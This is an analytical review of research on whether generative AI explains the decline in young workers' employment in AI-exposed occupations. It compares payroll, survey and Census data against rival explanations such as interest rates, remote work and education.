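Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the decline in entry-level employment to the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises, which began in March 2022 and were the steepest in four decades. They analyzed more than 238 million US job postings and found that vacancies in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, over six months before ChatGPT appeared, and then fell sharply. In their account, firms first stopped advertising jobs, and headcounts fell later because firms didn't replace workers who left.

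They add that AI could not have affected employment so quickly. In software development and customer service, almost half of the decline in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only opened ChatGPT's model to outside software developers that March, and it released the corporate version of ChatGPT in August. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

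Iscenko and Curto Millet also note that a general hiring freeze would shrink the youngest group most, because workers who aged out of it would not be replaced. If the group's workers were spread evenly by age and none left their jobs, it would shrink by a quarter in a year. In Iscenko and Curto Millet's postings data, vacancies for junior and senior staff in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as they would in a general freeze.

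Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that higher interest rates would hurt exposed occupations in particular because many of these workers are in industries they consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed. They also point out that job postings for exposed occupations fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible. In the payroll records, however, actual hiring fell less in exposed occupations during the pandemic.

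The economist Gregor Zens and two co-authors estimated how strongly employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues use these estimates to test the explanation. Occupations where employment responds strongly, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Controlling for this response changes the main estimate only from −0.179 to −0.178.

The tiny change is weaker evidence than it seems. The Zens estimates come from policy changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, whereas the 2022 rate rises may have worked differently in technology and finance. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a reply to the interest-rate argument, adds that the Zens estimates cover broader occupations than the AI scores and do not distinguish workers by age. If the control measures the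 wrong kind of sensitivity, it would leave the estimate unchanged even if interest rates were the cause.

Frank and colleagues took a different approach and reached the opposite result. They compared unemployment claims in more and less exposed occupations, and the difference moved with the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Without the interest rate in their model, exposure had a large and significant association with unemployment after ChatGPT's launch. That association disappeared once they allowed the effect of the rate to vary with exposure. However, their data cover only one steep rise in interest rates, so the apparent effect of rates could reflect anything else that worsened for office workers from 2022.

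Interest rates remain a plausible cause of the early decline, but they seem to be a poor explanation for the most recent one. Rates stabilized and then fell, yet the payroll data show the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers widening through June 2026. Monetary policy works with a delay, but a delay of several years is unlikely.

### Remote work

Remote work is a better-supported rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) start from the idea that a junior employee takes up some of a senior colleague's time, and the firm benefits later from what the junior employee learns. Working from home makes supervision harder and learning slower, so a junior hire becomes a worse investment. They cite research in which engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3 percent more feedback, with the largest gains for younger and newer staff.

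They assembled records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online career profiles, and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They then scored occupations on AI exposure and on suitability for remote work. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top of both, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom.

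Taken separately, the two scores predict almost the same decline in junior hiring. A two-standard-deviation increase in either score is associated with a drop of about 4 to 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, and of about 3 points in the share of postings that ask for no more than three years' experience. When Lambert and Schindler include both scores in one regression, the association with remote work remains, but the association with AI shrinks sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

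This kind of comparison can be unreliable when two variables are highly correlated, so the researchers checked the result in several ways. In one simulation, they found that errors in the AI score would have to be implausibly large for a true AI effect to be wrongly attributed to remote work. They also found that firms and regions that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than others with a similar mix of occupations. This is better evidence than an occupation score because it reflects what employers did, but it still isn't an experiment, since employers chose whether to offer remote work.

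In the payroll data, controlling for the same remote-work measure shrinks the estimate only from −0.179 to −0.152. Controlling instead for an older measure, based on whether an occupation's tasks can be done at home, shrinks it only to −0.173. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separately examined jobs that are hard to do from home, some of which, including bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, have fairly high AI exposure. Among these jobs, young workers' employment still grew more slowly in the more exposed ones, a difference that remote work can't fully explain.

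These tests use headcounts, while Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore reproduced Lambert and Schindler's specification as closely as they could with the payroll data. It follows each occupation within each state over time and gives more weight to occupation-state pairs with more hires. The table shows the change in the junior share between 2019 and 2025, in percentage points per standard deviation of each score.

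| Score | Entered alone | Entered together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06\* | −1.52\* |
| Remote-work exposure | −0.32 | +0.59 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Here the AI association holds and the remote-work association changes sign, which contrasts sharply with the original study. But the AI figures depend on the reference year, 2019. The AI coefficient for 2018 was −0.43 on its own and −0.59 with remote work included, so exposed occupations hired an unusually high share of juniors in 2019. Measured from 2018, the 2025 declines would be about 0.6 and 0.9 points, respectively.

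Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the opposite results to differences in the data. Online profiles and payroll records cover different people, and the payroll sample consists of long-standing ADP clients. Lambert and Schindler also define "junior" mainly by the seniority of the role, while the payroll version uses the worker's age. If remote employers began filling junior roles with older applicants, the junior share would fall when measured by age but not when measured by role. Nobody has yet applied both definitions to the same workers, so it's unclear whether the difference in data or in definition matters more.

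Household surveys provide modest support for remote work as an explanation. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, but some sign that unemployment was related to the availability of remote work. Tedeschi (2026), in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, sees growing evidence that working from home plays a meaningful role.

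The remote-work and AI explanations may not be fully separate. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming suggests that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that machines could later take over. Some research finds that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards. If remote work did prepare the way for AI, a regression that divides the decline between them would be misleading.

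Lambert and Schindler study the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and do not claim to rule out large effects of AI. They consider their finding fairly hopeful because firms can learn to supervise remote beginners, whereas jobs lost to AI would call for more drastic policies.

### Education

Controlling for an occupation's share of college graduates shrinks the payroll estimate more than any other control, from −0.179 to −0.091, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the sample of firms with records since 2021, the estimate shrinks from −0.193 to −0.059 and is not significant even at that level. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work makes little further difference.

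As with the codified-knowledge scores, this result can be read in two ways. Education could be a confounder, meaning that it affects young workers' employment separately from AI but is correlated with AI exposure. For example, the pandemic may have left recent graduates with weaker skills, leading employers to hire fewer of them. In that case, the smaller estimate is the better one.

Education could also be part of how AI affects employment, if AI replaces what colleges teach. Controlling for education then removes some of AI's own effect, so the larger estimate, without that control, is better. Similarly, a study of whether smoking shortens lives would find a smaller effect if it controlled for lung disease, because lung disease is one of the ways smoking kills.

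Brynjolfsson and colleagues present −0.18 and −0.09 as the ends of a range and do not choose between them. The regression cannot be used to decide which is right, because the estimate would shrink under either interpretation.

Direct comparisons are also limited because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates. This leaves no unexposed graduate occupations to compare with accountants or software developers. The researchers therefore looked separately at occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees. Young workers' employment in these occupations fell overall, with only small differences by exposure. A shock that affected only graduates could explain this, but not the divergence by exposure in occupations where few workers have degrees.

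Tedeschi reports that since December 2019, employment rates have fallen slightly more among young people without degrees than among young graduates. This is another difficulty for the idea of a separate shock to graduates. It also makes the decline harder to explain by AI alone, because young people without degrees are less likely to work in exposed jobs.

Frank and colleagues offer some evidence against the idea that AI has devalued what colleges teach. They used three million course syllabi to estimate how closely each graduate's program matched tasks that language models can do. Graduates of the closest-matching programs had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's launch, and earned more when they entered highly exposed occupations. The opposite would be more likely if employers had stopped wanting this knowledge. But the associations are small, the latest syllabi date from 2017, and students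 choose their own programs, so the evidence doesn't refute the idea.

In the November 2025 version of the Canaries paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded from the split between graduate and non-graduate occupations that pandemic schooling did not drive their results. In the August 2026 version, which includes the regression with the education control, they say more cautiously that schooling cannot fully explain the results.

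### Trends before ChatGPT

If more and less exposed occupations were already drifting apart before November 2022, part of the later gap may just continue that pre-trend.

Frank and colleagues, several of whom are affiliated with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, make the fullest case that job prospects in AI-exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT's launch. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. This risk is normally much lower in exposed groups than in others. The gap widened in 2020 and 2021, then shrank quickly from early 2022. After ChatGPT's launch, the risk in exposed groups leveled off, although a growing effect of AI should have made it rise.

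However, these records are a poor test of the payroll finding. The decline among young workers comes from reduced hiring, and graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. Risk was also unusually low in early 2022. Frank and colleagues note that risk after the launch was comparable to its pre-pandemic level, so at least some of the rise was a return to normal.

Their second dataset, of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, is better suited to the question. They found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of highly exposed jobs than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage. The shortfall existed before ChatGPT launched and hardly changed when it did. The same classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a wider problem for graduates.

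The payroll records also show a pre-trend. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models came into wide use, although they mentioned slower growth in the most exposed quintile from around 2020. In the August 2026 version, they measure the pre-trend and treat it as a main reason for caution. The table shows early-career employment in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed, with the average for 2018 and 2019 set at zero.

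| Date | Relative employment, in percentage points | Change since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 | – |
| Mid-2020 | +13 | +13 |
| November 2022 | About 0 | About −13 |
| June 2026 | −17 | About −17 |

Exposed occupations did relatively well early in the pandemic because many office workers could keep working from home. The relative position of young workers in these occupations then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took it below the pre-pandemic baseline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction would have stopped at the baseline, but the decline continued for more than three years.

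This is a good argument that the decline is not just an aftereffect of the pandemic, but it is less helpful for showing that something new began with ChatGPT. The decline was 13 points in about the first two and a half years and 17 points in the next three and a half years or slightly more, which is roughly 5 points a year in both periods. On these rounded figures, it did not speed up after November 2022.

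A single cause, such as remote work or weaker schooling, may have been lowering employment since before ChatGPT. Alternatively, the pandemic correction may have ended around late 2022, and AI then pushed employment down at about the same pace. The second explanation requires a coincidence, but not a far-fetched one, since the correction had to end at some point. The researchers conclude that the long decline is better explained by lasting changes than by temporary ones, and they name AI, disrupted education and remote work as possible causes.

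Using ChatGPT's release as the dividing line is also a problem. Frank and colleagues point out that language models improved continuously before and after it, and that employers may respond to what they expect AI to do, so no single date separates a period without AI from one with it. This weakens studies that date AI's effects to November 2022, but it also makes timing a less conclusive argument against AI as a cause. They also consider whether earlier tools could explain the rise in unemployment risk in early 2022. GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, became generally available that June, but it could hardly have affected legal or administrative jobs.

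Frank and colleagues see less conflict with the August payroll results than their paper's title might suggest. The 19 percent gap opened gradually rather than suddenly in November 2022, and it shrinks when the researchers control for education. Frank and colleagues think both patterns fit a general weakening of the market for new graduates. They say that settling the question would require records linking workers to firms' actual use of AI.

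### Comparisons inside the same firm

The occupation regressions cannot rule out that exposed young workers happened to work for the wrong companies. If many of them were at firms that lost customers or faced higher borrowing costs, their employment would fall for reasons unrelated to their tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by comparing exposure quintiles within the same firm. In simplified form, their model is:

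expected headcount = firm's usual headcount in the quintile × firm-wide change that month × quintile's relative change

The middle term is the firm-time fixed effect. Suppose a company has 40 young workers in its most exposed jobs and 40 in its least exposed. If it loses a contract and both groups shrink to 30, the firm-time effect accounts for the whole decline. If instead the more exposed group shrinks to 30 and the less exposed group only to 36, the more exposed group has fallen by about 17 percent relative to the other (30 ÷ 36 = 0.83). The regression combines such comparisons across firms.

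The firm-time effect removes any shock that affects all of a firm's young workers equally, including the effects of interest rates on the company as a whole. It does not remove shocks to particular occupations, such as a shift to remote work among office staff. It could also hide some effects of AI, such as the lost hiring if a company used AI to grow without hiring anyone new.

The Canaries paper's earlier headline figures, 13 percent with data through July 2025 and 16 percent with data through September, came from within-firm estimates. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpreted the result to mean that shocks to firms employing many exposed young workers did not cause the trends.

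Both percentages slightly overstate the decline. The regression produces log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. The 16 percent corresponds to an estimate of −15 log points, which is a fall of 14 percent. Employment in the least exposed group grew 16 percent relative to the most exposed group (1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16). The first version's −11.7 log points is a fall of 11 percent.

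In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that, with firm-time effects, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors caused at least part of the earlier decline. They thus partly concede that AI could not have transformed hiring by mid-2023. A start in 2024 would better fit the slow pace of corporate adoption.

The estimates changed again in the August 2026 version, for which the researchers added newer data, improved the matching of occupation codes and filled in missing codes. The table shows the results for workers aged 22 to 25 in log points relative to the least exposed quintile. The strict filters keep only firms with at least ten workers of that age in every month and an average of roughly two in each quintile. The minimal filters keep nearly every firm that the method can use.

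| Version | Data through | Filters | Most exposed quintile | Fourth quintile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Strict | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Strict | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Minimal | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no true difference. With the original filters, the estimate for the most exposed quintile has more than halved and is no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for the fourth quintile has held up. With minimal filters, both are significant, but the fourth quintile still shows the larger decline. If AI exposure were driving the pattern within firms, the most exposed quintile should show the largest decline.

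Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to changes in how they process the data. That is plausible, because many firms have only a few young workers in each quintile, so giving one of them a different occupation code can change a firm's figures considerably. Across millions of workers, such changes largely average out. But this explanation also means that the earlier, stronger results depended on codes that the researchers have since corrected. The finding that the decline became significant only in 2024 also predates these corrections, so it now deserves less weight.

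Even with minimal filters, the decline for the most exposed quintile is about 7 percent, roughly a third of the difference in the occupation regression. The two methods use different samples and weights, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the overall divergence comes from differences between firms, with those that employ many exposed young workers cutting back more than others. The cause could be AI, weaker demand for those firms' products, or both.

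### Why the headline figure changed

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced the within-firm estimate with the kept-pace shortfall of 19 percent. They acknowledge in their summary of the revision that the within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of specification.

Readers can follow the new measure's calculation without knowing any statistics, and the Canaries Dashboard supplies the data to update it every month. Because the measure pools large groups of workers, it is less sensitive to a few corrected job codes.

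The 19 percent figure is not adjusted for firms' circumstances, and that adjustment was the earlier versions' main defense against other explanations. The figure includes any decline caused by exposed young workers being concentrated at struggling companies. It also includes any part due to education, remote work or trends that began before ChatGPT.

The change also makes the headline figures of 13, 16 and then 19 percent look like a steady rise in one measure. With the original measure and filters, the latest figure would be a decline of about 5 percent that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers report this result openly, but they put it in the last part of a long appendix and titled their August summary with the claim that the gap "has widened to 19%".

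## Comparison with national surveys and government records

The tests so far use the records of long-standing ADP clients, so they can't show whether young workers in AI-exposed jobs have also fallen behind at other employers. National surveys and government records can help answer that. Several also show these workers falling behind, but estimates of the gap vary widely, and some studies of unemployment find no sign of it.

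### What each source can measure

The Current Population Survey (CPS) covers about 60,000 households a month and produces results within weeks. It includes people without jobs, whom payroll records miss, but it reaches very few young people in any one occupation. Among respondents aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 23 to 48 software developers a month, 30 to 63 customer service representatives, and 17 to 41 home health aides. In a group averaging 35 respondents, chance alone would typically move the count by about six people (the square root of 35), or 17 percent.

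The American Community Survey (ACS) also records age and occupation and is much larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could divide its young workers among five broad sectors and still have at least 500 respondents in each group. However, its data are annual and slow to appear. When they revised their paper in August 2026, the latest data were for 2024.

The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators come from administrative records that match workers to their employers. They cover employment, hires, separations and earnings by age, industry and state, and are not limited to a fixed set of surviving firms. They do not record occupations, so researchers have to measure AI exposure by industry.

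| Source | Age | Occupation | Main weakness for this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Yes | Yes | Very few young workers per occupation |
| American Community Survey | Yes | Yes | Annual, with a long delay |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Yes | No | Exposure known only by industry |
| ADP payroll sample | Yes | Yes | Only long-standing ADP clients |

### The gap in the American Community Survey

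Brynjolfsson and colleagues first tried to reproduce their results with the CPS. For single occupations, estimated employment of an age group often moved by 20 percent or more from one month to the next, so they turned to the ACS for a more reliable comparison. They sorted its workers into the same exposure quintiles and averaged the monthly ADP figures by calendar year to match. For workers aged 22 to 25, they then calculated:

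gap = (2024 employment ÷ 2022 employment in the most exposed quintile) − (the same ratio in the least exposed quintile)

Employment in the most exposed quintile grew 2.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed quintile in the ACS, and 13.2 points less in the ADP sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ACS estimate runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. This range includes zero, so the ACS alone does not establish that a gap exists. The range is also far from the ADP estimate, so sampling error in the ACS is unlikely to explain the difference between the two estimates.

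Differences in the kinds of workers the two sources count explain almost none of the discrepancy. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed members of the armed forces, unpaid family workers, the self-employed and part-time workers from the ACS data to make them more like the payroll sample, the gap barely changed, from −0.022 to −0.019.

### Agreement in office industries, disagreement in health and education

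The results by sector are more informative. In the table, a ratio of 1.133 means employment was 13.3 percent higher in 2024 than in 2022. The ACS figures cover full-time civilian employees aged 22 to 25.

| Sector | ACS, least exposed | ACS, most exposed | ACS gap | ADP, least exposed | ADP, most exposed | ADP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 1.133 | 0.920 | −0.213\* | 1.170 | 0.939 | −0.231 |
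| Goods-producing | 0.965 | 1.022 | +0.057 | 1.113 | 1.075 | −0.037 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 0.994 | 0.945 | −0.049 | 1.151 | 1.041 | −0.109 |
| Education, health and public administration | 0.881 | 1.126 | +0.245\* | 1.146 | 1.073 | −0.074 |
| Leisure and other services | 1.074 | 1.060 | −0.015 | 1.125 | 1.045 | −0.080 |

\* The 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. The ADP figures have no published intervals.

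In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are nearly the same in the ACS and the ADP sample. The ACS interval is wide, from −0.353 to −0.072, so the close match is partly luck. But employment in the most exposed quintile fell in both sources, by 8 percent in the ACS and 6 percent in the ADP sample, and the ACS figure is precise enough to rule out no change. This is good evidence that the decline in young workers' employment in these industries is not limited to ADP's clients.

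In education, health and public administration, the gap in employment growth between exposed and least exposed young workers is positive in the ACS and negative in the ADP sample. Employment of exposed young workers grew in both sources, by 13 percent in the ACS and 7 percent in the ADP sample. The sources differ mainly on the least exposed workers, whose employment fell by 12 percent in the ACS and rose by 15 percent in the ADP sample.

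Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of the divergence appears specific to their sample but its direction is consistent. This is fair for the overall figures, but the ACS gap is positive in two of the five sectors, which together account for about 44 percent of young workers in that survey.

### The comparison group explains most of the difference

ADP's tilt toward office industries can explain only part of the discrepancy. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by ADP's share of young workers in each sector gives an average of −0.126, close to the published −0.132. Using the ACS shares instead gives −0.109. Switching between the same two sets of shares changes the average of the ACS gaps by about 4 points. This method is rough because exposed and less exposed workers are distributed differently across sectors, but it suggests that the sector mix accounts for only about 2 to 4 points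 of the 11-point difference between the two sources.

Most of the difference between the ADP and ACS results comes from the least exposed workers. Between 2022 and 2024, their employment grew by at least 11 percent in every sector of the ADP sample, and therefore overall, compared with 0.1 percent in the ACS. For the most exposed quintile, ADP's overall gap of −0.132 then implies a change of between −2 and +4 percent, compared with −2 percent in the ACS. Employment of exposed young workers therefore held up about as well at ADP's clients as in the national survey, or slightly better.

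ADP's bias toward fast-growing firms therefore seems to distort the comparison, because it appears to have raised ADP's employment figures mainly for the least exposed jobs. Perhaps large, established employers added young warehouse and maintenance workers while smaller firms cut them, although neither source can confirm this.

The kept-pace shortfall of 19 percent is sensitive to this problem because it depends partly on growth in the less exposed occupations. If employment in those occupations had stayed level, the shortfall would have been 11 percent, the same as the actual fall in the more exposed occupations. The ACS comparison suggests that the 11 percent fall is a more reliable guide to the national change than the 19 percent shortfall, but it does not justify replacing one figure with the other, since it stops in 2024 and uses only the top and bottom quintiles.

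The relative decline in employment among exposed young workers appears in the payroll data for all four Census regions, so it doesn't depend on the Northeast, where ADP has many clients. Since November 2022, employment in the most exposed quintile has fallen by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. A sample with too many northeastern firms could still exaggerate the average decline.

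### The effect of new census weights

Part of the discrepancy may come from the ACS. The Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight, the number of people that respondent represents, so that the survey's totals match the Bureau's population estimates. It substantially revised those estimates for 2024, largely because it had improved how it measures international migration. It advises users to compare percentages and averages across years instead of totals where possible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare totals because their payroll measure is a change in headcount.

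The revision mostly changed the weights of non-householders, people whose home is not owned or rented in their name. Among young workers, 73 percent of the least exposed quintile were non-householders, compared with 62 percent of the most exposed, and the average weight of the least exposed workers fell by more. For example, suppose the survey reached 100 least exposed young workers in 2022, each representing 100 people, and 104 in 2024, each representing 96. The estimated total would barely change, from 10,000 to 9,984, even though the survey found 4 percent more of these workers.

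To gauge the effect, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with unweighted counts of respondents.

| ACS gap, ages 22–25 | Published weights | Unweighted counts |
|---|---|---|
| All employed | −0.022 | −0.047 |
| Full-time civilian employees | −0.019 | −0.042 |
| Same, professional, information and finance | −0.213 | −0.244 |
| Same, education, health and public administration | +0.245 | +0.112 |

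The gap for full-time civilian employees roughly doubles, but this increase removes only about a fifth of the difference from ADP. In education, health and public administration, more than half of the positive gap disappears. The 12 percent fall among the least exposed workers in that sector becomes a rise of about 5 percent, so the published fall looks doubtful.

The unweighted counts suggest that the published ACS gap is probably too small, but they leave most of the disagreement unexplained. They serve only as a check, because they do not correct for groups that are harder to reach and cannot show what the 2022 figures would have been under the new method.

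Shares are less sensitive to revised population totals. In the CPS, Atkinson and Yamco found that the share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third of jobs fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. This relative decline of about 5 percent is in the same direction as the payroll results but much smaller.

### Hiring in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators

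The strongest support for the payroll findings in government data comes from a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*. Tucker (2026) ranked combinations of industry and state by AI exposure and tracked employment among workers aged 22 to 24. After regression adjustments, their employment fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of these combinations over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It remained stable in less exposed industries.

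The 12 percent is close to the payroll shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025, but the two figures measure different things. Tucker measures exposure by industry, so a young receptionist at a software company counts as exposed and a young accountant at a construction company counts as less exposed. Mixing occupations would normally make an occupational effect harder to detect, but an industry measure is also more likely to pick up a slump in particular industries. A few sectors dominate Tucker's most exposed group, although the association between exposure and lower early-career employment also appears within most sectors.

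Tucker's data also help test whether hiring moved to firms outside the ADP sample. Early-career employment fell in exposed industries, which suggests that start-ups in those industries did not hire most of the junior workers whom established companies no longer wanted. The decline does not rule out a move to less exposed industries, such as a bank hiring fewer young programmers while a hospital hires more.

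As in the payroll data, the decline came mainly from fewer hires. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it was calculated from a smaller number of young workers. For example, an industry that employs 100 young people and hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40 percent. If its young workforce shrinks to 75 and it hires 30, the rate is again 40 percent, even though it hires a quarter fewer young people. Earnings growth slowed slightly, much like base pay in the ADP sample.

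Tucker then used a triple difference to separate young workers' problems from those of their industries. This method compares the change for young workers with the change for older workers in the same industries, then compares that difference between more and less exposed industries. Suppose employment in more exposed industries falls 10 percent among young workers and grows 2 percent among older workers, a difference of −12 points. If the figures in less exposed industries are −1 and +3 percent, a difference of −4 points, the triple difference is −8 points.

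This adjustment makes the timing less clear. Tucker's simpler estimates show hiring falling immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the triple-difference estimates give some evidence that trends in employment, hiring and separations had changed around the start of the pandemic. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons. Even so, job gains and backfill hires (replacements for people who have left) dropped abruptly for young workers relative to older workers in the same industries when ChatGPT was released.

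An abrupt drop in late 2022 closely matches the date of ChatGPT's release but, like the early decline in the payroll data, it came before most companies could have made much use of AI. The timing is therefore weaker evidence that AI caused the drop than it first appears.

Tucker also tested the role of interest rates by estimating how industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Industries highly exposed to AI were not especially sensitive to these changes on average. Unexpected changes through 2023 could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025, but they did not explain the rapid fall in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this as evidence that interest rates played a limited role, but their own occupation-level control for interest rates suggests an even smaller one, since it left their main estimate almost unchanged.

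### Unemployment by occupation

Much of the apparent evidence against the payroll findings comes from studies of unemployment that use the Current Population Survey (CPS). *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, a 2025 report by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Eckhardt and Goldschlag found no aggregate effect of AI on the labor market, and that the Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and total employment.

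The lack of an aggregate effect does not contradict the payroll data, which show only modest differences by exposure across workers of all ages. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points if all the young workers missing from the most exposed jobs had become unemployed.

A more recent CPS analysis finds the opposite pattern in unemployment by occupation. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed commentary from November, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving jobs any faster. This agrees with the payroll evidence that the employment decline comes from fewer hires rather than more departures.

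The finding is harder to reconcile with Atkinson and Yamco's results through September 2025. They found that unemployed young people's chances of finding highly exposed jobs had declined about as much as other groups' job-finding rates. The main change was among people entering the labor force. But Atkinson and Yamco chose not to sort unemployed people by their previous occupation, whereas Kaymak studies unemployed workers from exposed occupations. If a former receptionist took longer to find work in a shop, Kaymak's measure would worsen, but Atkinson and Yamco's might not.

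Atkinson and Yamco had good reason for their choice, because the CPS records an unemployed person's most recent occupation, not the one they are looking for. A computer science graduate who worked in a café during college and cannot find a programming job therefore counts as an unemployed café worker. If AI were closing off first jobs, some of the resulting unemployment would appear in occupations with low AI exposure, so unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of the problem the Canaries Dashboard was built to detect.

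### Graduates and other young people

Other researchers sort young people by education instead of occupation. The unemployment rate has risen more for recent graduates than for young people without degrees, and many people have taken this as a sign of AI's effects. Ozimek and Goldschlag, in *AI and Young Adult Jobs*, argue that the comparison is misleading because the unemployment rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work.

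The unemployment rate can fall even when fewer people are working. In a hypothetical group of 100 young people without degrees, 70 have jobs, seven are looking for one, and 23 are doing neither, so their unemployment rate is 9.1 percent (7 ÷ 77). If three workers then lose their jobs and do not look for new ones, and two job seekers give up, the rate drops to 6.9 percent (5 ÷ 72), although only 67 people are working.

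Ozimek and Goldschlag found that young people without degrees had disproportionately stopped looking for work. They therefore used the employment rate, the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who have jobs. It had fallen for graduates and slightly more for those without degrees. Leaving out students did not change the conclusion, and made the results for those without degrees a little worse relative to graduates.

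They conclude that the puzzle is why young people of all education levels are falling behind. They doubt that AI is the main reason, because too few young people without degrees hold jobs that AI could easily replace. Between 2018 and 2021, customer service representatives made up 2.7 percent of employed 22- to 25-year-olds, and data entry workers another 0.2 percent.

This is a strong objection to the claim that AI has mainly hurt graduates, but a weaker one to the payroll findings, which compare occupations rather than education levels. In the ADP sample, exposed young workers also fell behind in occupations where few people have degrees. Customer service and data entry are only two of many exposed occupations. Still, the falling employment rates among young people without degrees are hard to reconcile with the solid growth in less exposed jobs at ADP's clients. This mismatch is another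 reason to doubt that the payroll comparison group represents the country.

The most direct test of recent graduates' prospects is Fairlie and Wu's study of the summer of 2026, which covers people aged 22 to 25 who were no longer in school and whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. They focused on June, July and August because a new class enters the market then, and unemployment in those months is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which companies used AI widely enough for an effect on graduates to show.

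Unemployment rose in June and then eased, as it usually does. It was not significantly higher than in the previous four summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted the "sidelined unemployed", who want a job but are not actively looking for one. Including them added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate, but the rate still had not risen significantly.

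This is useful evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates in 2026, but it is less informative about a small or gradual effect. Comparing 2026 only with years since 2022 could miss damage that had already happened, and the CPS can detect only large changes in such a narrow group. If it reached 1,000 recent graduates in each of two summers and found 8 percent unemployed in the first, the rate would have to change by about 2.4 percentage points for the change to be statistically significant.

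### How employment can fall without much unemployment

A person who fails to get an AI-exposed job may take a different job, stay in school or stop looking. Only someone who keeps looking without finding work adds to official unemployment. The table shows a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people in which employment changes by the same percentages as in the payroll sample.

| Situation | Before | After |
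|---|---|---|
| In more exposed jobs | 500 | 445 |
| In less exposed jobs | 400 | 440 |
| Unemployed | 60 | 70 |
| Neither working nor looking | 40 | 45 |
| Unemployment rate | 6.3% | 7.3% |

Employment here is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace, but the unemployment rate rises by only one percentage point, which is too little for the Current Population Survey to detect reliably in a group of this size. The young people who moved to jobs less exposed to AI are not unemployed, though they may be worse off if those jobs pay less or do not use their training.

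The studies also cover different people. Many graduates become nurses or teachers, while many exposed jobs, such as customer service, do not require a degree. Graduate unemployment could therefore stay level while employment fell among young people in exposed jobs, and the reverse is also possible. For these reasons, Fairlie and Wu's results and most of Ozimek and Goldschlag's findings are compatible with the payroll data.

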